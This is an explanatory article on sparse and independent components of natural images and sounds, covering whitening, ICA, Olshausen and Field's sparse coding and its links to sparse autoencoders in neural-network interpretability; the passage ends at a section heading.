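# Sparse and independent components of natural images and sounds, and what they predict about neural network features

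## What sparse and independent mean for images and sounds

Natural image statistics is the study of regularities that photographs of the world share and random arrays of pixels lack. The same methods apply to recorded sound. Researchers cut images and recordings into small pieces, treat each piece as a list of numbers, and look for a set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild any piece. They may choose the patterns so that each piece needs only a few of them, or so that the amounts depend on one another as little as possible. For photographs, either choice tends to produce small oriented edges and bars. Most of this work began in neuroscience, as an attempt to explain why cells in the visual system respond as they do.

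Sparsity and independence also matter in the study of artificial neural networks, which are programs whose numerical weights change during training on examples. A feature of a network is a property of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle, that the network's internal activity represents. According to the theory of superposition, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, if few of the features are present at once. The simplest version of the theory assumes that features are sparse and independent. Both words have more than one meaning in practice, and distinguishing those meanings takes a little mathematics.

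### A patch as a weighted sum of patterns

A patch is a small square cut from an image, or a short window cut from a sound. Listing its values in a fixed order gives a vector. A square of 12 by 12 pixels becomes 144 numbers, and a hundredth of a second of sound at 16,000 samples a second becomes 160. Pixel values here are measured relative to an average grey, so negative values are darker than average.

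The linear model writes the patch as x = As. The vector x is the patch. Each column of the matrix A is a basis function, a pattern that goes into the patch with some weight, and the vector s lists those weights, the coefficients. Take a patch of only two pixels, side by side, and two basis functions: a₁ = (1, 3), which is brighter on the right, and a₂ = (3, 1), which is brighter on the left. With coefficients s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 the patch is

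x = 2 · (1, 3) − 1 · (3, 1) = (−1, 5).

The basis functions stay fixed from patch to patch, and only the coefficients change.

Recovering the coefficients from the patch requires filters. A filter is a vector of weights, one per pixel, and its response is the sum of the pixels multiplied by their weights. If the basis functions are orthogonal (at right angles, so that the products of their matching entries sum to zero), each one serves as its own filter, apart from a scale factor. The two patterns above are not orthogonal, since 1 · 3 + 3 · 1 = 6. Using a₁ as a filter on the patch (−1, 5) gives 14, or 1.4 after division by the squared length of a₁, but the true coefficient is 2. The error arises because a₂ overlaps a₁, so the a₂ part of the patch also contributes to the response.

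The correct filters are the rows of the inverse matrix, W = A⁻¹ in the notation of *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001). In the example they are (−1/8, 3/8) and (3/8, −1/8), and their responses to (−1, 5) are exactly 2 and −1. The first filter has a negative weight on the left pixel, although a₁ is positive there, because the filter has to cancel the contribution of a₂. Pictures of a basis function and its matching filter can therefore look quite different, so a reader comparing two papers needs to check which one each paper shows.

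The matrix A may also have more columns than the patch has pixels, which makes the basis overcomplete. A then has no inverse, and many sets of coefficients rebuild the same patch, so a further rule has to pick one. One such rule is to prefer sparse coefficients, which is part of the model that Olshausen and Field (1996) fitted to photographs in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. In that model, the coefficients result from competition among the basis functions rather than from fixed filters.

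### Correlation, whitening and independence

The linear model alone does not determine which basis to use. That choice rests on statistics collected over many patches.

Suppose two separate fair coin tosses set the coefficients s₁ and s₂ to +1 or −1. Four patches then occur equally often: (4, 4), (−4, −4), (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The variance of a pixel is its average squared distance from its mean, which is (16 + 16 + 4 + 4)/4 = 10 for both pixels. Both means are zero, so the covariance is the average product of the two pixels, (16 + 16 − 4 − 4)/4 = 6. Because the variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, 6/10 = 0.6. The textbook *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) gives a correlation of about 0.9 for real neighbouring pixels.

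Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the patches vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For the four patches, the first direction is (1, 1), along which both pixels brighten together, with a variance of 16. The second is (1, −1), with a variance of 4. Positions along these two directions are uncorrelated. Dividing them by their standard deviations, 4 and 2, also gives them equal variance, which completes the whitening of the data. The four patches are now at (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41).

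The whitened coordinates are still not the coin tosses that generated the data, and they are not independent. Two variables are independent when the probability of every pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, so knowing one variable does not help in guessing the other. Each whitened coordinate is nonzero in half of the patches. If they were independent, both would be nonzero in a quarter of the patches, but they are never both nonzero.

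Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves the problem. The four points become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally likely, and the coordinates are the two coins again. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for this final rotation. Variances and correlations can't be used to find it, because white data stay white under any rotation. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) describe ICA as a rotation, a rescaling and a second rotation, which is estimated from higher-order statistics, meaning all statistics other than variances and pairwise correlations.

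ICA fails on Gaussian data (data that follow the bell curve), because a white Gaussian cloud is perfectly round and looks the same after any rotation. ICA also returns an answer when the data never came from independent sources. Simoncelli and Olshausen therefore call the name a bit of a misnomer, since the output is the most independent set of linear coordinates the method could find, and those coordinates may not be independent.

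### Heavy-tailed, mostly zero, independent

The usual number for sparseness is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a zero-mean variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3:

excess kurtosis = E[s⁴] / (E[s²])² − 3.

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. For a coin with values +1 and −1, it is 1 − 3 = −2. For a variable that is zero 80% of the time, +1 10% of the time and −1 10% of the time, the variance and the fourth moment are both 0.2, so the excess kurtosis is 0.2/0.04 − 3 = 2. The Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially and symmetrically on both sides, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

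Kurtosis is easy to compute but very sensitive to outliers. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of 1,000 values with unit variance, one of which equals 10. That value alone contributes 10⁴/1000 = 10 to the fourth moment, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7 whatever the other values are. They prefer measures that grow more slowly for large values, such as the average absolute value, which is lower for a sparser variable of the same variance.

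A variable with high kurtosis is heavy-tailed, meaning that it is more sharply peaked at zero than a Gaussian of equal variance and has more extreme values. It need not ever be exactly zero, and a Laplace variable almost never is. A variable can also be zero most of the time and still have lighter tails than a Gaussian. For example, one that is zero 60% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −0.5. However, a variable that is nonzero with probability p has an excess kurtosis of at least 1/p − 3, so any variable that is zero more than two thirds of the time must have positive excess kurtosis.

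Independence is separate from both, because it concerns how coefficients vary together. The two coins are independent without being sparse in any sense. Coefficients can also have heavy tails without being independent or ever exactly zero. Suppose two independent Gaussian variables are both multiplied by the same random scale, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The products are never exactly zero, and each has an excess kurtosis of 1.92. They are uncorrelated because their signs are independent, but they are not independent themselves. When one is large, the scale is probably 3, so the other is probably large too. Statisticians call this a scale mixture. This dependence is a realistic concern for images, because a high-contrast patch raises many filter responses together.

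Two coefficients can be mostly zero without being heavy-tailed or independent. For example, they might share a switch that is on in 40% of patches. Each coefficient is +1 or −1 at random when the switch is on, and zero otherwise. Both are then zero in 60% of patches, and they are dependent because they are always nonzero together.

Shared switches also show why Hyvärinen and colleagues distinguish the sparseness of a coefficient from the sparseness of a representation. If 100 coefficients are all on in the same 1% of patches and off in the rest, each coefficient is very sparse over the whole collection, but all 100 are active in every patch where any of them is. In the accounts of sparse coding that follow, "sparse" usually means that any one patch needs few basis functions, while published histograms usually measure the sparseness of individual coefficients.

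### What the power spectrum of photographs contains

Any image is a sum of sinusoidal gratings, striped patterns of light and dark that differ in spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) and orientation. Each grating has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Power is amplitude squared. The same description applies to sounds, with pure tones in place of gratings.

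In photographs of natural scenes, power falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, so stripes twice as fine carry about a quarter of the power. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, found this in six photographs from England and Greece, chosen to exclude buildings, roads and other artificial objects. He expected exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite later measurements with a slightly lower exponent, 1.8 or 1.9.

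Under the 1/f² law, every octave holds about the same total energy. An octave, the frequencies between f and 2f, fills a ring in the two-dimensional plane of frequencies, and the ring's area grows as f², which offsets the fall in power. Moving the camera closer or further away shifts energy between octaves but leaves the overall pattern unchanged. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considered this scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of such images. Simoncelli and Olshausen's review leaves its cause open. Edges are an obvious candidate because they have a 1/f² spectrum themselves, but others have argued that the sizes and distances of objects determine the fall in power.

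A second regularity is translation invariance. The correlation between two pixels depends on their displacement and hardly at all on their position in the patch. This holds well for small patches and less well for whole photographs, where the sky is usually at the top.

Translation invariance almost dictates the result of PCA. The principal components are the patterns that the covariance matrix (the table of covariances between all pairs of pixels) only rescales. Let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels at distance d along a row, and multiply the matrix by a wave cos(ωn), where n numbers the pixels. The entry for pixel m is

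Σₙ c(n − m) cos(ωn) = cos(ωm) · Σ_d c(d) cos(ωd).

The sum on the right is the same for every m, so the wave is only rescaled. It is therefore a principal component, and the rescaling factor is the power at that frequency. In a finite patch, the borders change the result somewhat. The same result holds in the two-pixel example, where (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the only waves that fit. PCA would have returned them for any correlated pair of pixels with equal variances, whatever patterns had produced the data.

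This matches experiments on photographs. The principal components that Olshausen and Field computed from 8-by-8-pixel patches spread over the whole patch. A few of the first ones looked oriented, but only because they combined a small number of low frequencies. Hyvärinen and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel patches and found no meaningful spatial structure after about the first 50 components. They also computed the 100th component from each of ten random samples of patches and got visibly different patterns, because many components have nearly equal variance and sampling noise determines which one comes out 100th.

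### Why edges depend on phase

PCA uses only variances and covariances, and for translation-invariant images these hold the same information as the average power spectrum. Phase is absent from both, and edges depend on phase. The sum

sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …

converges to a square wave, which jumps abruptly from dark to light at x = 0. Its amplitudes fall as 1/f, as in photographs. The jump exists because every term rises through zero at the same place. Slide each sinusoid sideways by a random distance and the power spectrum stays exactly as it was, but the edge disappears. A click in a recording works the same way in time, as many frequencies line up at one instant.

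Several demonstrations on images support this point. Simoncelli and Olshausen show Gaussian noise with the spectrum of a natural image, and it contains no edges or contours. They also show a photograph whitened to remove its correlations, and its lines and edges are still plainly visible. Hyvärinen and colleagues swapped the phases and amplitudes of two photographs. Each hybrid looked more like the photograph that supplied its phases, partly because the two amplitude spectra were so similar that swapping them changed little. The effect was not very strong in one of the hybrids.

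Olshausen and Field ran a more direct test on a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within a radius of eight pixels and synthesised a new image to match, but it had no lines. When they matched the joint distribution of whole 3 by 3 pixel blocks, a much smaller neighbourhood, the short oriented strokes returned. Determining a line's orientation takes at least three points, and no collection of pairwise statistics includes the joint distribution of three points.

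All of this means that photographs are far from Gaussian, so higher-order methods such as ICA have something to work with.

### Redundancy reduction and sparse coding

The idea that a sensory system should exploit these regularities predates their measurement. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy, a term from information theory, is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. In his smallest example, two nerve fibres enter a relay and two leave it. Each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs, four possible outputs and 24 ways to pair them without loss. The economical pairing assigns silence to the most common input and the firing of both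 fibres to the rarest.

Barlow took the idea further in a passage he labelled speculation for entertainment only. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with a few words from a vocabulary of about 10,000. He suggested that the brain, with a vocabulary of a million cells, might represent everything a person senses at one moment by the activity of very few cells, perhaps only one.

In a 1987 paper, Field made the idea measurable. He described an image by the responses of many Gabor functions. Each is a sinusoid under a bell-shaped envelope, so it responds to a small region, an orientation and a band of frequencies. He varied the width of the frequency band while keeping the number of functions roughly equal to the number of pixels, and measured how much of the total variance the most active few per cent of the functions carried.

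The best bandwidth depends on the images. For a field of scattered dots, where 1% of the pixels are lit, broad bands (small functions, close to single pixels) concentrated the variance best. Narrow bands did best for a sum of ten gratings, which a full Fourier transform can represent with only 10 nonzero coefficients out of 65,536. The six photographs fell in between, and with one possible exception their best bandwidth was 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, close to that of simple cells, a class of neurons in the visual cortex. Field did not regard six photographs as proof. He had also compared only Gabor functions and one close variant, so a quite different set of patterns might have done better.

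Field was explicit that this code does not reduce redundancy. It has as many numbers as the image has pixels, and it keeps the information. The redundancy moves from correlations among pixels to a lopsided distribution of responses, in which most are small and a few are large. Barlow later moved to a similar position. The human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, and the first visual area of the cortex probably has about a billion neurons, which is hard to reconcile with compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression, and that a good code turns hidden redundancy into a form that is easy to recognise.

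Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, argued that the goal is sparseness. A compact code, such as one produced by PCA, describes every image with the same small set of units. In a sparse distributed code, only a few units respond to any one image, but all are equally likely to respond over the whole class of images. Field proposed high kurtosis in the units' responses as the sign of a sparse code. Across 55 calibrated scenes, kurtosis peaked when the units' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. He attributed the structure that makes sparse coding possible to the phases of the images' Fourier components.

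Field chose his filters by hand and measured heavy tails in their responses. He did not measure exact zeros, and heavy tails in single responses do not show whether the responses are independent. A network that learns to name the object in a photograph is trained only to reduce its errors, not to be sparse. It is therefore unclear whether it should learn features that match the sparse, independent causes of images and sounds, if such causes exist. It is also unclear whether the network can store many of these features in few dimensions, as superposition requires, because the coefficients of real patches may be small without being zero and may rise and fall together.

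## Olshausen and Field's sparse code for photographs

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes an algorithm that starts with random patterns instead of hand-picked filters and adjusts them until a few at a time can describe any patch of a photograph. The patterns became small oriented edges and bars. No earlier learning algorithm had produced a set of patterns that together covered the whole patch and were each localized, oriented and tuned to a band of frequencies.

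### The cost function

Olshausen and Field based their argument for the method on entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value. The separate entropies of several variables add up to their joint entropy if the variables are independent, and to more than that otherwise. Lowering the separate entropies without losing information about the image therefore makes the coefficients less dependent. Olshausen and Field looked for coefficients with heavy-tailed distributions because such distributions have low entropy for their variance. They called it a conjecture that photographs allow such a code.

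In the notation x = As, the cost of describing a patch x by coefficients s is

E = ‖x − As‖² + λ Σᵢ g(sᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is the sparseness penalty, in which g penalizes each coefficient, λ weights the penalty against the error, and σ sets the scale. Olshausen and Field tried |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²) for g, with similar results. All three give a lower penalty when the activity is concentrated in few coefficients. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but the sum of |s| is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, and the sum of log(1 + s²) is 0.69 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

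The penalty is also the negative logarithm of a prior, the probability distribution that the model assumes for the coefficients before it is given any patch. In their companion paper, Olshausen and Field match log(1 + s²) to the Cauchy distribution and |s| to an exponential distribution, which is the Laplace distribution when s can have either sign. Because the penalty is a sum over coefficients, the prior is a product over them, so the model assumes that the coefficients are independent.

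### Inferring the coefficients

Learning alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E for one patch. Following the slope of E downhill, each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ sⱼ − (λ/2σ) g′(sᵢ/σ).

Here bᵢ is the plain response of basis function i used as a filter. Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of basis functions i and j, which measures their overlap. The middle term subtracts from each coefficient what the overlapping functions account for, and the last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

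Suppose two patterns of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, the image equals the first pattern, and the inner step minimizes (error squared) + 0.4(|s₁| + |s₂|). Plain filtering gives responses of 1 and 0.8, so the second pattern appears strongly present although it is absent. The inner step starts with both coefficients at zero, where they rise at rates of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If each step is half the current rate, the coefficients move from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.3), then (0.48, 0.29) and (0.52, 0.25), and end at (0.8, 0). The second coefficient rises and then falls as the first accounts for more of the image.

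At (0.8, 0) the remaining error is 0.2 times the first pattern, and the squared error plus the penalty is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. Increasing s₂ slightly would reduce the squared error at a rate of 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32 but raise the penalty at a rate of 0.4, so s₂ stays at zero. The best description that uses only the second pattern has a coefficient of 0.6 and a total of 0.64. The penalty also makes inference underestimate the first pattern's coefficient, returning 0.8 when the true value is 1, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

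Explaining away is the suppression of one explanation by a better one. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely. Rain would account for the wet lawn, so there is less reason to believe the sprinkler was on, even though the wet roof has no direct bearing on the sprinkler.

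The penalty determines whether the smaller coefficient reaches exactly zero. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so a weak coefficient stays there. The function log(1 + s²) is flat at zero, so it barely pushes very small values toward zero. Replacing |s| with log(1 + s²) in the example, with the same weight of 0.4, gives coefficients of about 0.66 and 0.20. Olshausen and Field used the logarithm for their photographs, so the coefficients in their main result are heavy-tailed but generally not exactly zero.

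The outer step changes the basis functions. It multiplies the reconstruction error by each coefficient, averages over many patches, and adds a small fraction of the result to the corresponding basis function:

Δaᵢ = η ⟨(x − As) sᵢ⟩.

Each patch changes only the basis functions whose coefficients are nonzero for that patch. In the example, only s₁ is nonzero and the error points along the first pattern, so the first pattern would grow longer. A longer pattern needs a smaller coefficient, which lowers the penalty without improving the description. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field continually rescaled each basis function so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

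### Ten photographs and 192 basis functions

Olshausen and Field trained on ten 512 by 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first applied a filter with gain f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), where f is spatial frequency and f₀ is 200 cycles per picture. The factor f whitens the images by offsetting the 1/f fall in amplitude. Without it, the squared error would depend mainly on the low frequencies. The exponential factor removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts.

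Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from these images and used them to train 192 basis functions, which started with random values. They computed the coefficients of each patch with a standard optimiser, which stopped when the objective function changed by less than 1%. They updated the basis functions once every 100 patches, and the functions settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

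Nearly all the basis functions became localized, except those with the lowest frequencies. They were oriented, and together they covered the positions, orientations and scales in the patch. Their mean bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, and they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide (the standard deviation was 0.5 for both measures). The code reproduced the patches with a squared error of 10% of the image variance.

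Olshausen and Field compared the learned functions with the random starting ones at the same penalty weight. Learning lowered the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised their kurtosis from 7.0 to 20. They do not define kurtosis, but they say that even the random functions had "positive kurtosis due to sparsification". The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is always positive, so the remark only makes sense if the figures are excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 from that ratio.

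The random functions behind the baseline of 7.0 had nothing to do with photographs, yet their coefficients were heavy-tailed because the inference step itself pushes weak coefficients towards zero. Differences in contrast between patches probably contributed too. A heavy-tailed histogram of inferred coefficients is therefore weak evidence that a basis suits the data. The increase from 7.0 to 20 with the same inference procedure is better evidence.

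The evidence for independence is less direct. A drop of 0.6 bits in each of 192 coefficients lowers the sum of their entropies by about 115 bits per patch. If the code kept all the information about the patch, the coefficients must have become less dependent. But a code can also lower its entropies by discarding information. Olshausen and Field did not measure the joint entropy, and they controlled for lost information only through the squared error.

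Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on three sets of artificial images with known parts. The parts were single pixels in the first set, gratings that filled the patch in the second, and overlapping Gabor functions in the third. Each pixel in the first set was switched on independently, with a strength drawn from an exponential distribution. Starting from random values, the algorithm recovered the true parts in every case. It learned unlocalized gratings when the images contained gratings, so it does not produce localized, oriented patterns from every input. The tests also show that it can recover parts that overlap. The artificial images were sparse by construction, however, so the tests do not show that photographs are made of such parts.

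### Overcomplete dictionaries

A set of basis functions is also called a dictionary. The 1996 dictionary was overcomplete even though it had only 192 functions for 256 pixels, because the filter had removed the high frequencies. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland estimated that similar preprocessing leaves about 100 independent dimensions in a patch of this size, which makes the dictionary about twice overcomplete.

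Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined how the sparseness penalty then selects among the many sets of coefficients that rebuild the same patch. Add to the earlier example a third pattern, so that the three are

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), a₃ = (0.8, −0.6).

An image equal to a₁ is also equal to 0.625a₂ + 0.625a₃. Both descriptions are exact, but the sum of |s| is 1 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so minimizing the penalty gives a₁ alone. The solution with the smallest sum of squares uses all three patterns, with coefficients of about 0.44, 0.35 and 0.35, and a fixed set of linear filters can compute it.

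Sparse inference uses only the functions needed to represent a given image, so the coefficients are a nonlinear function of the image even though the image is a linear function of the coefficients. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells. If the error term is zero and there are no more functions than pixels, only one set of coefficients can produce each image, and the model becomes formally equivalent to ICA. Bell and Sejnowski found similar edge-like components using ICA.

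In their 2009 study, Olshausen and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries simply contain more edges. They trained on about a million patches from 50 photographs, with the |s| penalty. A dictionary of 100 functions, no more than the data require, consisted of familiar Gabor-like shapes with bandwidths around 1.5 octaves. They then made the dictionary 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete and set the penalty so that 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients were nonzero.

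As the dictionary grew or the code became sparser, the single cluster of shapes broke up. The largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 functions, contained long ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings. The ridges and blobs covered their positions fairly evenly, but the gratings left gaps. Olshausen and colleagues think it plausible that ridges encode edges and contours, while blobs encode corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A blob placed on a long edge may have a large filter response, but its coefficient stays at zero because a ridge fits the edge better.

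Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, also found that a tenfold dictionary describes images with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients at the same accuracy, though it brought only modest gains in removing noise. The features that sparse coding predicts for photographs therefore depend on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, as well as on sparseness itself. They are usually small oriented edges when the dictionary is about as large as the data require.

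### Differences from visual neurons

The title of the 1996 paper refers to simple cells, the cortical neurons whose bandwidths Field had compared with his filters. Olshausen and Field cite measurements showing that these cells have bandwidths of about 1.5 octaves and respond to regions about twice as long as they are wide. The learned functions had a narrower bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, which Olshausen and Field considered reasonably similar. They also mapped how each coefficient responded to single spots of light, which is closer to what a physiologist measures. The maps looked like the basis functions but were somewhat smaller, because competition makes each unit more selective.

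The receptive fields of cortical cells also have more diverse shapes than the elements of the 1996 dictionary. Rehn and Sommer addressed this with "hard sparseness", which limits the number of active units instead of their total activity. According to Olshausen and colleagues, this yields a range of shapes closer to that in the cortex, and the shapes in their own large dictionaries are also more diverse.

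The model also did not account for movement. Olshausen and Field named the direction selectivity of simple cells, and the strongly nonlinear responses of later neurons, as open problems. The 2009 study addressed movement by training a model on film. The model used pairs of basis functions that share an amplitude, with a phase that shifts the pattern between them. A second layer trained on those phases learned motion.

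The match with simple cells is limited evidence about the brain's objective, because Olshausen and Field expected other algorithms built on similar principles to produce the same shapes.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply the same model to the inside of neural networks. The vector x is no longer a patch but the activity of one layer of a trained network, usually a language model, although researchers have also applied the method to image networks such as InceptionV1. The autoencoder computes

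s = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = As + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder, whose columns form the dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|sᵢ|, which is the 1996 cost with the absolute-value penalty.

| | Sparse coding, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whitened patches of photographs | Activity of a network layer |
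| Reconstruction | Weighted sum of basis functions | The same, plus a constant |
| Error | Squared | Squared |
| Sparseness | Penalty on each coefficient | Penalty on each coefficient, or a rule that keeps the k largest (TopK) |
| Sign of coefficients | Either | Usually never negative |
| Inference | Separate optimisation for every patch | One pass through a trained encoder |

The last row is the largest change. An encoder unit of this kind has one filter and one bias, and its output does not depend on whether another unit fits the input better. In the example with three patterns, a₁ is a positive mixture of a₂ and a₃, so any filter that responds positively to a₁ also responds positively to a₂ or a₃, and only the bias can cancel that response. The filter (5, 0) with a bias of −4 gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for the other two. But when the input is a₂ at twice the contrast, the same unit gives 5 ·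 1.6 − 4 = 4, although a₁ is absent. Iterative inference on that input, with the penalty of 0.4|s|, returns 1.8 for a₂ and zero for the others.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that when there are more sparse sources than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover them all, even where a better method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Vafaii and colleagues, including Olshausen, proved a related limit for the probability that a feature is present. Their proof does not apply to TopK autoencoders, because whether a TopK unit fires depends on all the other units.

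In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by using an encoder instead of iterative inference. Their artificial data had 768 dimensions and 3,072 true features, about 60 of them active at a time. They trained a ReLU autoencoder, kept its dictionary, and replaced the encoder with iterative inference. The average correlation between inferred and true coefficients rose from 0.833 to 0.975, and the share of variance reconstructed rose from 0.659 to 0.885. The features in this test were exactly zero most of the time and switched on independently, so the result is weak evidence about data that lack those properties.

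Better inference helps only if the dictionary is right. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made the same replacement and found that it did not close the gap. The learned dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions, whereas iterative inference with the true dictionary was nearly perfect. This is compatible with what Choi and colleagues found. When they increased the number of true features to about 12,000, the autoencoder failed to learn the dictionary, and better inference raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

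The encoder can also affect which dictionary training finds, because each dictionary update uses the coefficients it infers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives evidence that one-pass inference favours nearly orthogonal dictionaries, which would fit strongly overlapping features poorly. Choi and colleagues therefore used iterative inference throughout training, along with a correction for shrinkage and a penalty on similar functions that are active together. Separate training runs on activity from four vision and language models then agreed more closely, and the agreement between their coefficients was 13.3% higher than for the best earlier method.

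The extra computation is considerable. For a dictionary four times overcomplete on the small language model Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues needed about 70 times as much arithmetic per input at inference as a ReLU autoencoder, and about nine times as much training time. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a compromise, an encoder with five repeated steps.

Results on language models do not all favour iteration. O'Neill and colleagues trained iterative and one-pass models on GPT-2 Small and found their features about equally interpretable, though they suspect their iterative version was poorly tuned. Vafaii and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and tested how well a single feature could detect a concept. Their iterative method reached an accuracy of 0.789, against 0.774 for the best one-pass model they trained on the same amount of data. A different iterative method scored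 only 0.751, so the gain cannot come from iteration alone. The method of Vafaii and colleagues also changed how the dictionary learns rare features.

Sparse autoencoders keep the 1996 assumption of independence, and on image networks they extend it to the patches of an image. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the usual objective sums a separate loss for each patch, so shuffling the patches leaves the total unchanged. In the vision network DINOv2, however, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activity better than random patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues added a term that links neighbouring patches, and the features then covered whole regions more often but captured somewhat less fine detail.

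## Bell and Sejnowski's independent components of photographs

Olshausen and Field penalized large coefficients and hoped that the result would also be close to independent. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (1997), Bell and Sejnowski optimized for independence directly. They used ICA to look for 144 filters, as many as there are pixels in a 12 by 12 patch, whose responses to photographs depend on one another as little as possible. Most of the filters were small, oriented edge detectors, and their responses were sparser than those of other whitening filters.

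### The rotation that whitening leaves open

Let the rows of the matrix W be the filters, so that u = Wx lists their responses to a patch x with mean zero. The responses are white if

WᵀW = ⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹,

where the angle brackets denote an average over patches. If W satisfies this condition, so does RW for any rotation R, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. With 144 pixels, W has 20,736 entries. The condition fixes 10,440 degrees of freedom, and the other 10,296 belong to the rotation. As Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) put it in *Independent Component Analysis*, whitening solves half of the problem.

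PCA chooses the rotation by requiring the filters to be at right angles. Symmetric whitening, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA, requires W to be a symmetric matrix. For the two-pixel patches described earlier, with variance 10 and covariance 6, it gives the filters (3/8, −1/8) and (−1/8, 3/8). Up to scale, each takes one pixel and subtracts a third of its neighbour. These happen to be the correct filters for the two coins, but ZCA would give the same filters for any other pair of patterns with the same covariance.

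Higher-order statistics can distinguish between rotations. Suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, have Laplace distributions with variance 1, so each has an excess kurtosis of 3. A filter on the whitened data returns y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, which also has variance 1. Hyvärinen and Oja use two properties of the quantity E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])², which equals the excess kurtosis when the variance is 1. It adds up over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies it by α⁴. Therefore

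excess kurtosis of y = 3 cos⁴θ + 3 sin⁴θ.

At 45 degrees, cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ are both 1/4, so each mixture has an excess kurtosis of 1.5. The excess kurtosis is 2.25 at 22.5 degrees and reaches 3 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where y is one of the sources, possibly with its sign reversed. Rotating the axes to maximize the kurtosis therefore recovers the sources. Their order, sign and scale remain unknown. For example, doubling a basis function and halving its coefficient leaves the patch unchanged.

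The example is a case of the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. An equal mixture of n such Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of 3/n. The same reasoning applies to sources with lighter tails than a Gaussian. The two coins have an excess kurtosis of −2 and their 45-degree mixtures have −1, so the search has to minimize kurtosis.

With two Gaussian sources, the formula gives zero at every angle, and no other statistic can identify the sources' directions, because the cloud of points is round. ICA still works if only one source is Gaussian. If s₁ is Laplace and s₂ is Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 3 cos⁴θ, which is largest along s₁ and leaves s₂ as the remaining direction. If several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still find the others, but its choice of axes among the Gaussian sources is arbitrary.

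When the data are not a mixture of independent sources, the same search finds the directions with the least Gaussian responses. Statisticians call this search projection pursuit.

### The infomax learning rule

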